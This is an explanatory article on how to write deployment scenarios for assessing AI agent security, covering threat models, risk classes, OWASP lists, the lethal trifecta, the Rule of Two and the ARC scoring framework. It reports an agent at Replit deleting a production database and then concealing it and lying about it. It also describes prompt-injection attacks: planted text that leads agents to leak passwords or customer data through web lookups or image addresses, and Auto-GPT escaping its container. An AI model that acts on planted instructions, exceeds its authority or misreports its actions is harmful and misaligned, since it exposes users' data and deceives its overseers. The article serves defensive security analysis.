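# Representative deployment scenarios for analysing the security risks of AI agents

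## What is a deployment scenario, and why study agent security through one?

A deployment scenario describes an AI agent in use, in enough detail to trace how an input could lead to harm. It records the agent's job, what its credentials permit, where its tools run, what it can read and where it can send data. Security analysts write these scenarios because they can learn fairly little about how much damage an agent could do by examining its language model alone.

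Suppose a company uses a language model to suggest code in its programmers' editor, where a programmer accepts or discards each suggestion. The same model also runs commands by itself on a server that holds the credentials for the company's production systems, the live ones that customers use. An attacker adds a sentence to a shared code file, telling any AI that reads it to send out whatever passwords it can find. The same model reading the same file might only show the programmer an odd suggestion in the editor, but on the server it may send out the passwords before anyone looks.

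Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes deployment as the step that binds a model's capability to authority, and treats every new tool call as another trust boundary, where less trusted data meets more trusted components.

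In the data from *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a configuration decision affected agents' compliance in small firms far more than the choice of model did. That study is not about attacks, so it supports the argument only by analogy. The choice of model still matters, because a model that more often ignores planted instructions makes the server safer. NIST, the US standards agency, asks in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) how threats vary with model capability as well as with tool use, hosting and use case.

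### The basic terms

An *agent* is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A *tool* is a function the model can call to inspect or affect something outside itself, such as one that sends an email. An agent asked to fix a failing test reads the code, edits it, runs the test again and tries something else if the test still fails. The suggestion feature in the editor is hardly an agent, which is a large part of why it is safer.

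A *harness*, rather than the model itself, runs the tools. It is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context and tools, and to the place where those tools run. When the model outputs a request to run a test, the harness starts the test and passes the output back. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, warns readers not to assume that a harness confines the agent. Isolation depends on the surrounding machine and its controls.

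A *credential* is something a computer system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as the key that lets a program use a cloud storage account. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the authority its task needs, so an agent that writes documentation may read the code but not delete it. The rule is much older than agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

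*Ambient authority* makes least privilege hard to maintain. This is authority an agent has only because its environment holds credentials or privileges, without a grant for the task. For example, if a programmer logs in to a cloud provider and then starts an agent in the same terminal window, the agent can act on that login even though nobody decided that it should.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A customer's email might contain a line telling the company's assistant to forward the whole thread to an outside address. The attacker needs neither an account nor direct access to the assistant. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, attributes the weakness to agents interpreting text as intent, so a small planted instruction can overturn an entire plan.

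### Goel's threat model and risk classes

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they can do, and what the analyst takes for granted. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) sets one out for agents that run in the cloud. Goel assumes that the agent is benign but fallible: it acts according to its training and instructions, but may misread a request, make errors or be misled by hostile input. Attackers can influence what the agent reads, through prompts, the contents of a code repository or outside data sources, but cannot tamper with its code or infrastructure. Goel also assumes that all machines, interfaces and workflows work as designed.

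Goel's fourth assumption is that the risk stems from agents having more authority than their tasks require, and that this excess is hard to remove without breaking something useful. This is closer to a thesis than an assumption. An analysis that starts from over-privileged tools will tend to find them, so the paper's conclusion that many agent risks are architectural deserves somewhat less weight. The other three assumptions are useful because they isolate the harm that remains when nothing is broken, such as when a company has patched every server it owns but still loses its keys because of a sentence in a text file.

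Within these limits Goel distinguishes six classes of risk:

- Capability–intent mismatch: the agent has tools that reach beyond its purpose, as when a code reviewer with a command line can change files outside the review.
- Ambient authority leakage: privileges in the environment carry over into whatever the agent runs, so that cloud credentials in its container (the packaged environment it runs in) open company storage while it processes an untrusted repository.
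- Indirect secret exposure: a secret escapes through a log, an error message or a similar side route, such as a failed build that prints a key.
- State persistence and propagation: a change outlives the agent's session, as when an altered configuration file affects later releases.
- Prompt injection and instruction override: hostile text displaces the agent's instructions and, because the agent has tools, can lead straight to an action.
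- Composition and chaining: steps that are harmless one by one add up to harm, as when reading a file, processing it and writing out the result lets whoever controls the input write files where they like.

Capability–intent mismatch is easy to confuse with ambient authority leakage, but only in a mismatch did somebody choose to give the agent the power in question. A developer who gives a documentation agent a command line creates a mismatch. If someone has also forgotten a key on the machine where that command line runs, the agent's access to the key is ambient authority leakage. The two problems need different remedies, because taking away a tool leaves the key on the machine.

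Prompt injection also describes how an attacker gets in, whereas most of the other classes describe what the attacker then finds or what the damage looks like. One incident can therefore belong to several classes. For example, a planted comment steers the agent into running a command, the command picks up a key from the environment, and the key ends up in a log. Goel acknowledges that the classes overlap and often compound. They are more useful for describing the steps of an attack than for sorting incidents, because a tally by class would count many incidents more than once. The paper accordingly follows the classes through three scenarios (a coding assistant, a build pipeline and an organisation-wide assistant), and adds a short informal model of an agent system and a small experiment.

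### Attack lists, component models and scenarios

Most practitioners learn about security through ranked lists of attacks rather than scenarios. The best-known lists come from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open-source community that maintains one Top 10 for applications built on language models and another for agents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the top three risks in the 2026 language-model list are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, in that order. The agent list appeared in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) attach a real incident to most of its ten entries, which range from hijacked goals to rogue agents.

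Lists are useful for covering a wide range of risks. The agent list includes forged messages between agents, and false alarms that one defensive agent passes to others until they shut down a healthy network. It also includes a finance clerk who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant claims to have checked the policy. An analyst who imagines one agent and one user would probably think of none of these. The project also drew on thousands of real incidents for the 2026 language-model edition, evidence that a single analyst lacks.

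But a company cannot tell from a list which entries apply to it, or how badly. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for systems that fetch documents to help a model answer. It catalogues 41 risks and filters them by six properties of the deployment, because a system with no network connection has no network risks and a text-only system has no risks from images. NIST raises the same problem for agents, asking how to assess a particular system when not every threat applies to every system.

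Attack names also separate things that occur together. Natanzi and Tang describe a single attack that arrives in a poisoned document, hides behind unusual characters, extracts the system's hidden instructions and then calls a tool with too many permissions. An attack list would split it into at least three entries. Excessive agency, another entry on the list, describes a deployment more than an attack. It means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, which is nearly the same idea as Goel's capability–intent mismatch. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity singles it out as the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

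In its guide, OpenAI instead recommends starting with discrete components, which it considers easier to threat-model than broad systems. It suggests four: the tasks, keys and tokens an agent uses; the software and hardware it runs on; the gateways that check its requests; and the tools and resources it can reach.

Analysing one component at a time has several advantages. An access token is small enough to reason about completely. Someone can list the services it opens, suppose that a thief has it, and narrow its scope the same afternoon. Components are also often shared. A company with two hundred agents may have a single gateway, and an engineer who secures it improves every deployment without writing a scenario for each. Responsibility is easier to divide as well, because the supplier of an outside tool can provide its own threat model and audits, which OpenAI advises customers to request.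 When one connector changes, the review can start with that connector. The approach also applies outside AI. BCS's *Cyber risk assessment in a post IS1 world* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre endorses component-driven analysis, which helps an organisation deal with its most severe risks first, but also endorses system-driven analysis, which starts from the purpose of the whole system.

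An example in OpenAI's guide shows why checking each component separately is not enough. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoices can keep moving. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, every component would permit the payment, yet the company would have made a legal commitment that nobody authorised. Renewing subscriptions was not part of the agent's task, but neither the token nor the gateway can check an action against the task unless someone has put the task into the policy. OpenAI therefore wants combinations to be tested, because an agent that can access sensitive data and send messages outside the company could disclose that data, even if each capability passed its own review.

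A scenario shows that relation because it starts from a job and follows one input through to an effect. At each step, the analyst can ask what authority is available and what would stop the action if the agent were wrong. After recommending components in its guide, OpenAI takes the same approach to a coding agent that encounters hostile text in a repository. It advises tracing the path from low-trust content to a consequential effect and finding the independent boundary that limits it.

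Scenarios are limited to what their writers include. A scenario with only one agent cannot include forged messages between agents, however common these are in practice. A scenario also doesn't show how often its events occur, and a vivid one can seem typical when it isn't. Goel concedes that generic scenarios may not capture all real-world variation. A sensible analyst would write the scenario first, check which attacks from an existing list could occur in it, and then closely examine the components along the dangerous attack paths.

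### What the threat model leaves out

Goel's assumptions exclude three things that matter in practice, one of which is software bugs. NIST also sets ordinary software flaws aside, because agents share them with every other kind of program. This is a reasonable division of labour, but attackers can combine these flaws with weaknesses specific to agents. In a demonstration that Sotiropoulos recounts, text on a web page led Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, to download and run a script, which then used a misconfiguration to break out of the agent's container and run code on the host machine. Goel's model covers only the first half of that path, so an analyst who relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that the container had confined the script.

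Model poisoning, which means tampering with a model or its training data before deployment, is also excluded. SC Media reports that data and model poisoning is fifth on OWASP's 2026 language-model list, and NIST treats deliberately placed backdoors as a separate category. Poisoning a running agent's stored memory is different and fits within Goel's classes of prompt injection and state persistence. A backdoored model could misbehave in response to a cue that looks nothing like an instruction, which a filter searching for planted instructions would miss.

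Goel's model assumes a "benign but fallible" agent, which by definition excludes one that pursues aims of its own. NIST includes uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives or satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. OWASP's agent list has an entry for rogue agents, with an incident at the software company Replit as the example. In Sotiropoulos's account, the agent invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database, then, in words he attributes to Replit's chief executive, "hid it and lied about it". A fallible agent could well have deleted the database, but the concealment is harder to fit into Goel's model. The incident alone cannot show whether the concealment reflected an aim or was merely a fluent false answer.

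The exclusion matters less for some conclusions than for others. An agent's access does not depend on its motives, so an inventory of its authority applies equally to a tricked, mistaken or disloyal agent. OpenAI asks for controls that hold when agents are "mistaken or misaligned" for much the same reason. The exclusion matters more for defences that control what an agent reads. Under Goel's assumptions, an agent that reads nothing an attacker could have written is safe from attackers, though not from its own errors. But cleaning up the input would do little about an agent with aims of its own, and that agent's account of its actions would no longer be good evidence.

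## What should a scenario record about authority, environment and access?

Goel models an agent system as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T is the set of tools it can call, E is the environment in which the tools run, and P is the authority and privileges available to the agent. In this model, risks arise when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and tool calls inherit the excess, particularly when untrusted input influences those calls.

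A simple example for testing the model comes from OpenAI's guide, which describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose the agent works for an online shop with 40,000 cases on file, each containing a customer's messages, address and orders. It can also open web pages to track parcels. In one version of the deployment, an employee approves each reply before it is sent, while in the other the agent sends its replies itself.

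Goel's surplus, the agent's excess authority, is P − P_min(t), where P_min(t) is the smallest set of permissions with which the agent can complete task t. It contains every permission in P that the task does not need. To answer a complaint about one late parcel, the agent has to read one case, look up one parcel and save one draft. If its credential opens every case in the system, permission to read the other 39,999 is excess.

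The excess depends on how the analyst words the task, though. If the task is "answer customer complaints", the agent may need nearly all of those cases over a few years, so the same credential has almost no excess. An analyst who wants to know what one malicious email could reach should use the narrower task of answering one complaint. Even then, the minimum access may be unknown in advance, because the complaint could turn out to refer to an earlier order. An agent with no excess access can still do harm, for example by sending a customer's address to the wrong person.

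Goel mentions untrusted inputs when explaining the model, and lists network access as something an environment can grant, but the tuple has no term for inputs or outgoing channels. Suppose the shop's agent used to read notes typed by staff and now reads customers' emails. M, T, E and P are unchanged, yet anyone with an email address can now send text to the model. Outgoing channels are easy to miss. A web lookup fetches information, but it can also send out a customer's details in the address of the requested page. A fuller model is therefore A = (M, T, E, P, I, O), where I lists the inputs and who can write to them, and O lists the destinations that data can reach.

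Natanzi and Tang define a deployment scenario with a different tuple, S = (M, C, D, T, A, H). Its terms are the model, the process that assembles its prompt and context, the data sources, the tools and external interfaces, the delegated authority, and human oversight together with incident response. H improves on Goel's model, which has no place to record who makes the decision when approval is enforced. Enforced approval appears there only as a smaller P, because the agent no longer has permission to send. But S has no separate term for the environment, so an analyst using it could overlook a key left on the machine.

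### A record to fill in

A tuple is only a reminder of where the analyst should look. The details are specific to a deployment, not a product. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explains that a vendor's documents can establish what a product is capable of, but the institution's configuration establishes what the installed copy can access and do.

Here is a record with ten fields, filled in for the version of the shop's agent that needs approval.

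| Field | What to write down | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The job, worded narrowly enough to check an action against it | Summarise the open case and draft a reply |
| Identity and credentials | The account the agent uses, whom it acts for, how long its credentials last | Its own service account, with a key that never expires |
| Authority held directly | Every action those credentials permit | Read all 40,000 cases; save summaries and drafts |
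| Authority through other processes | Anything more privileged that the agent can set off | None without approval; the mail system sends approved drafts |
| Environment | Where the tools run and who operates each part | A container on the shop's server; an outside company runs the model |
| Inputs by trust | Each source and who can write to it | Customers' messages (anyone); order data (the shop); web pages (their owners) |
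| Destinations | Everywhere data can go, including side routes | The case system, the model provider, any web page the agent opens |
| Stored state | What outlasts the session and who reads it later | Summaries, which the agent rereads when the customer writes again |
| Independent decision points | Where something other than the agent can stop an action | An employee approves replies; nothing checks web lookups |
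| Reversibility | Which effects someone can undo | Drafts and summaries, but not disclosures |

Someone who knew only that a human approves the agent's replies would probably have missed the unchecked web lookups.

Authority is the hardest part to fill in when one party acts for another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's effective authority should be the intersection of the permissions along its chain of delegation, minus any that have expired. If an employee who may read only French cases starts an agent that may read every case, the agent should be able to read only the French ones. According to Tallam, existing policy engines typically check just one member of the chain, often the most recent caller. In this example that is the agent, so the employee would gain access to every case. The record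 should state which of these rules the system enforces, whatever its designers intended. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also raises the question of what an agent may do on behalf of another agent that calls it. The record should also list processes with more authority than the agent, such as build pipelines.

The record should also note whether any control keeps track of what the agent has already read, because an earlier action can make a later one unsafe. Tallam gives the example of an agent that may normally send data outside, but should lose that right for the rest of the session once it reads confidential content. A policy engine that judges each request separately cannot enforce this. Similarly, the shop's agent can safely look up a web page only before it has opened a case.

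NIST defines an agent's environment as the locations where its actions take place, which is broader than where its tools run. The shop's tools run in a container, but their effects can reach a customer's inbox. Separate entries for environment and destinations record both. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists seven trust boundaries. The container's security depends on the one between the agent's runtime and its host machine. Another lies between memory and future sessions. If a customer plants an instruction in an email and part of it survives in the summary, the agent may read it weeks later as the shop's own text.

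*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) offers a ready-made record, modelled on the component lists that software suppliers provide. It has ten groups of fields. Some of the fields are missing from the record above, such as fingerprints that show when someone has changed the agent's prompts, and an entry for whether investigators could reconstruct an incident from the logs. Users can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, which is sensible because few companies would complete a form that required their full prompts and raw credentials.

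Dutta and Moharir filled in their record for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to the completed records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software identified the type of every change, but this was a limited test because they made the changes in the same fields that the software compares. The record lists the authority an agent is declared to have, so the software can't detect when an administrator widens a permission without updating the record.

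### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing deployments. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible after security controls are enforced. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result the agent can cause before it needs an independent decision.

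If the shop's agent sends its own replies, one planted instruction could make it email other customers' details to an attacker before anyone reviews the message. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can only draft that email. But as OpenAI points out, approving the send does not undo the sensitive read or prevent disclosure through another permitted path. The agent could use its web lookup to leak the same details by putting them into the address of a page that the attacker controls. The maximum completed effect is therefore much the same with or without approval.

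Two changes to the configuration would help far more, and neither requires a model that is better at resisting planted instructions. If the shop's own software copied each parcel's status into the case, the agent would no longer need web access, and the worst it could do by itself would be to write a misleading draft or summary. If the agent's credential opened only the current case, a leak would affect one customer instead of 40,000.

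The decision also has to be independent. The same sentence could mislead a second language model that reads the same case, and OpenAI advises against relying on advisory checks alone to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. Goel lists approval fatigue among the drawbacks of human review, and an employee who has approved two hundred harmless replies may not read the next one closely. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it touches and its destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service.

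These measures have no units. They work well for comparing versions of one deployment, as here, but are of little use in deciding whether a possible leak of addresses is worse than a possible mistaken payment.

Who can limit the harm depends on who runs the agent. OpenAI distinguishes between *enterprise-managed* agents, which run on infrastructure that the customer controls, and *platform-managed* agents, where a provider operates the platform and the harness. With an enterprise-managed agent, the customer manages the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the model provider runs the model and processes the data it receives. With a platform-managed agent, the provider takes on more of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping each customer's data separate. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what it may access and when someone has to approve an action.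 Hybrids are also possible. A connector that the customer runs remains the customer's responsibility even when a remote agent uses it.

The distinction is useful when something goes wrong, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in where it is drawn. Stopping a task and revoking its credentials are separate operations, and with a platform-managed agent the shop might depend on the provider for one of them. The shop should find out which before an incident. Under either arrangement, whenever the agent reads a case, the text goes to the outside company that runs the model.

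### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Filling in a full record takes time, and two short tests have become popular with developers. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Willison lists attacks of this kind on many products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's official connector for agents. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out.

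The shop's agent has all three properties in both versions, because the approval step doesn't restrict the web lookup. Outgoing channels are often hard to spot. Willison notes that loading an image, or offering a link for someone to click, can also send data out. If the shop's review screen automatically loaded images in drafts, an image address could leak a customer's details as soon as the employee opened the draft, before she approved anything.

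*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) turns the trifecta into an automatic rule. In its example policy, an agent that can read the database may not send external email or make web requests, and the software removes the external permission if the agent would otherwise have both. The rule is stricter than Willison's test because it blocks the combination even when every input is trustworthy. It would make the shop's agent much safer, though a company with many harmless internal agents might find it frustrating.

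The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who persuades the shop's agent to promise refunds, or to mark every complaint as resolved, doesn't need to get any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

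An agent that needs all three requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The idea comes partly from a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. Under that rule, programmers may choose at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's example of an email assistant closely resembles the shop's agent. Meta would let it read strangers' messages and private mail if it writes only to trusted recipients or a person checks each draft. The shop's approval step meets this condition for replies but not for web lookups. For a travel assistant that searches the web, Meta would prohibit visits to addresses the agent has constructed. The same restriction would close the gap in the shop's web lookups.

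Willison (2025), *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the rule but raises one objection. Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe", but an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher there, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without such access can only change things that don't matter. Under this definition, an analyst can apply the rule only after working out which systems matter, which is most of the work.

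The rule applies only "within a session", which leaves another gap. The shop's agent might read a customer's message containing a planted instruction, save a summary that includes it, and treat that summary as trusted internal data in the next session. Each session could satisfy the rule even though the instruction passed from one to the next. Meta cautions that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

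Both tests assume that filters cannot reliably catch planted instructions, and there is good evidence for this. Willison describes an October 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks as they went. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although for the majority, attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations.

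### Scoring the example on twelve dimensions

Companies with hundreds of agents usually want a rating as well. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The table applies its definitions to three versions of the shop's agent: one that sends replies without approval, one that needs approval, and one that needs approval and has no web access.

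| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Sends by itself | Approval | Approval, no web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| System reach | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 3 | 3 | 1 |
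| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing harm | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Control authority | Orchestrates fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or "crown-jewel" data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines data across sessions or by inference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external paths | 3 | 3 | 1 |
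| Average | | 2.25 | 2.08 | 1.33 |
| Tier | | High | High | Medium |

Several of these scores are debatable. Privacy laws in many countries regulate customers' personal data, so a stricter scorer could give data sensitivity a 3. The saved summaries might justify a 3 for persistence or aggregation. Any one of these changes would raise the last version from medium to high.

This is because of how ARC determines the tier. An agent is low-risk if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and high-risk if any dimension scores 3. Liu and colleagues keep the average to distinguish medium from low, but as written it never changes the tier. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already makes the agent medium- or high-risk. A separate five-level autonomy rating can raise the tier,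 and its highest level makes an agent high-risk by itself.

Twelve dimensions with three possible scores give 531,441 combinations. Before the autonomy rating is applied, one of them is low-risk, 4,095 are medium-risk and the other 527,345, over 99%, are high-risk. These counts do not predict how many real agents would be high-risk, because real agents are not spread evenly over the combinations. When Liu and colleagues score an illustrative profile for each of seven agent types, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none are low-risk. Even a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions is medium-risk, although their extension for coding assistants suggests it would be low-risk.

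The scores behind these tiers are not very stable either. Liu and colleagues say that transaction agents execute purchases and payments, yet give them a 1 for action authority, which their rubric reserves for read-only or advisory agents. A 3 would fit the definition better and would move the category from medium to high. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

They also anticipate the complaint that the rule is too strict, and answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their example is a decision-support system that handles regulated data and averages only 1.42, so a tier based on the average alone would have hidden its most serious exposure. This is a good argument against averaging and for using the rule to pick out agents that need a closer look. But the controls for the top tier include third-party validation and may include board approval, and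 a board that has to approve most of a company's agents will not examine any of them carefully.

Combining scores differently can cause the opposite problem. Dutta and Moharir calculate a score out of 100 from six inputs, including autonomy, data sensitivity and weak governance. Of their 13 agents, one falls in the high band, none fall in the critical or low bands, and the other 12 fall between low and high. A simpler test, whether an agent combines high autonomy with powerful tools, separates them better, because seven of the 13 do. It is unknown whether those seven cause more harm, because the evaluation tests the records rather than the agents in use.

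With the scores above, ARC rates the shop's agent fairly well. It rightly puts the first two versions in the same tier, because both could leak every customer's data, and it moves the agent to a lower tier once the web lookup is removed. But if the shop counts its customer data as regulated, all three versions are high-risk. Removing the lookup would then leave the tier unchanged, even though it would reduce the worst completed effect from a leak of 40,000 customers' details to a misleading draft or summary.

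## How are representative deployments chosen?

A company with two hundred agents will not write a scenario for each one, so it has to choose a few deployments to represent the others. A deployment is representative of a class if it has the features that determine that class's risk. Analysts can choose deployments based on how common they are, how much harm they could do, how their structure differs from the others, and the evidence from incidents.

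Suppose most of the company's agents summarise meetings and one pays suppliers. An analyst should choose a meeting agent to give advice that most employees can use, or the payment agent if the main worry is large losses. Choosing by harm is slightly circular, because the analyst has to estimate the harm before writing the scenario that is supposed to reveal it, but a rough estimate from the ten-field record is usually enough.

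Analysts can choose deployments by structure, picking ones that differ in the route from an input to a harmful effect. This stops them from writing three scenarios about the same weakness, but a deployment with an unusual structure may have few users.

Incidents prove that an attack route works outside a laboratory, but the public record depends on where people look. Liu and colleagues cite the security researcher Ari Marzouk, who reported over 30 vulnerabilities in more than ten AI coding tools in December 2025. Anyone can install and test a coding tool, whereas a payroll agent inside a company will produce few public reports however insecure it is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that documented security incidents are concentrated in browser agents, which click and type on web pages for a user. But only five of the 30 products it covers are browser agents,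 and the documented prompt injection weaknesses affect two of those five.

### Typical cases and worst cases

A company can use a typical case to decide which protections every agent should have by default, and a worst case to estimate how much it could lose and decide whether to run a particular agent at all. Suppose 99 agents could each cost the company at most £1,000, and the hundredth could cost it £10 million. A typical agent represents 99% of the agents but less than 1% of the total possible loss. Yet if the company applied rules written for the £10 million agent to all 100, the other 99 would be needlessly slow to use.

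Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows a similar gap. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile was over 45 minutes by early January 2026. A scenario in which the user watches the screen is realistic for 45 seconds of work, but during the longest stretches the user may well have left the room.

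The two kinds of case are easy to mix by accident. Liu and colleagues describe the profiles they score for ARC as typical. But for coding assistants they score an autocomplete tool, the mildest of their four deployment models, while for physical agents such as vehicles they assume the full autonomy of the riskiest case. They put knowledge assistants in the middle tier even though some handle regulated data, which was enough to put decision-support systems in the top tier. A reader comparing the profiles might conclude that coding assistants are safer than decision-support systems, but Liu and colleagues' own guidance is to expect the top tier for a coding assistant connected to production systems.

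### Four published sets

Besides Goel and Liu and colleagues, two projects at NIST have published sets of cases. One is at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes three use cases for this project, which is about how agents prove who they are and what they may do. The other project is *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An overlay adapts the controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system.

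| Set | Cases | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Goel | Coding assistant; build pipeline; enterprise assistant | How the agent comes to have too much authority |
| Booth and colleagues | Workforce efficiency; security; software development and deployment | The business purpose |
| NIST overlays | Generative assistant; predictive system; single agent; multiple agents; controls for developers | The technology, and who applies the controls |
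| Liu and colleagues | Autonomous agent; coding assistant; decision support; physical agent; knowledge assistant; tool-using agent; transaction agent | Function, autonomy, environment, and authority and reach |

Goel explains his choice only briefly, saying that the scenarios are "intentionally generic and reproducible" and focus on architectural patterns. He does not claim that they are the most common or most harmful deployments, and he does not measure prevalence. The best argument for them is that they show three different routes to excess authority, each of which a company could close without affecting the others. The coding assistant finds credentials in its environment, the pipeline agent uses the authority of the process it starts, and the enterprise assistant has more authority than many of the people it serves.

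Two of Booth and colleagues' cases overlap with Goel's. Their software case combines his coding assistant and build pipeline, and their workforce case, in which agents manage calendars and draft policy documents, resembles his enterprise assistant. Their security case, in which agents analyse security information and recommend or take action, has no counterpart in Goel's set. Booth and colleagues single it out as having elevated risk because the data are so sensitive.

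Booth and colleagues limit the project to enterprises because organisations have more control over their own agents and can see more of what they do. This is a practical reason, not one of the four grounds. It makes sense for a laboratory demonstration, but agents that are easy to control are unlikely to represent those that are hardest to control. The project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, and may cover public-facing and individual agents later. Booth and colleagues describe their cases as possibilities, and asked for comments until April 2026 on which use cases organisations actually have.

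NIST's overlays use much broader categories. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* distinguishes the multi-agent case from the single-agent case by whether several agents coordinate their actions. DHInsights, a trade publication, gives enterprise copilots and coding assistants as examples of the single-agent case, so all three of Goel's scenarios would probably fall under one overlay. Such an overlay could require every agent to have its own identity. A rule on whether an agent should be able to start a build would be harder to include, because that ability matters greatly for one of Goel's agents and hardly at all for the others.

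NIST has not published the agent overlays. It planned to work through the use cases one at a time, with a first public draft early in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the only overlay material listed was an outline for predictive AI from January. NIST also changed the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS that day, following an executive order directing federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The five use cases are otherwise the same.

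ARC has the most categories, but they overlap. Liu and colleagues use a question-answering agent as an example of both a knowledge assistant and a decision-support system, and these types are in different tiers. Claude Code, one of their examples of a coding assistant, also fits their definition of a tool-using agent. A company that classified its agents by type alone could therefore choose the more convenient label. Liu and colleagues advise users to score the specific system instead of inferring its risk from its type.

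### How people use agents

Researchers have more evidence about how common deployments are than about the harm they could do, but they count different things. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public interface for developers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Software and other IT work accounts for 67% of these tools and 90% of downloads.

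*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found a much more even spread. Of the 69 deployed systems for which respondents named a field, 48% were in technology, 44% in finance and banking and 42% in corporate services, with some systems in more than one.

These results are compatible. Suppose a company has one coding agent that makes 300 tool calls to fix a bug and one refund agent that makes three calls to issue a refund. If each does one job a day, coding accounts for 99% of the calls but only half of the agents. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents deployments with many calls. A count of deployments is usually the better guide for choosing representatives, because an agent can do serious damage with one call.

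Each sample has its own bias. Pan and colleagues received 306 valid survey responses between July and October 2025 and based their main results on 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found respondents through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. Still, 40% of the systems in the survey mainly serve external customers, and neither Goel nor the NCCoE includes such a case. Sampling bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

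Stein has download figures for 3,854 of the servers that provide the tools, but cannot see whether anyone uses a tool after downloading it. The figures also leave out companies' private tools. The trend is more informative than the levels. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An analyst who chose representative agents in November 2024 would mostly have chosen agents that only read or analyse information.

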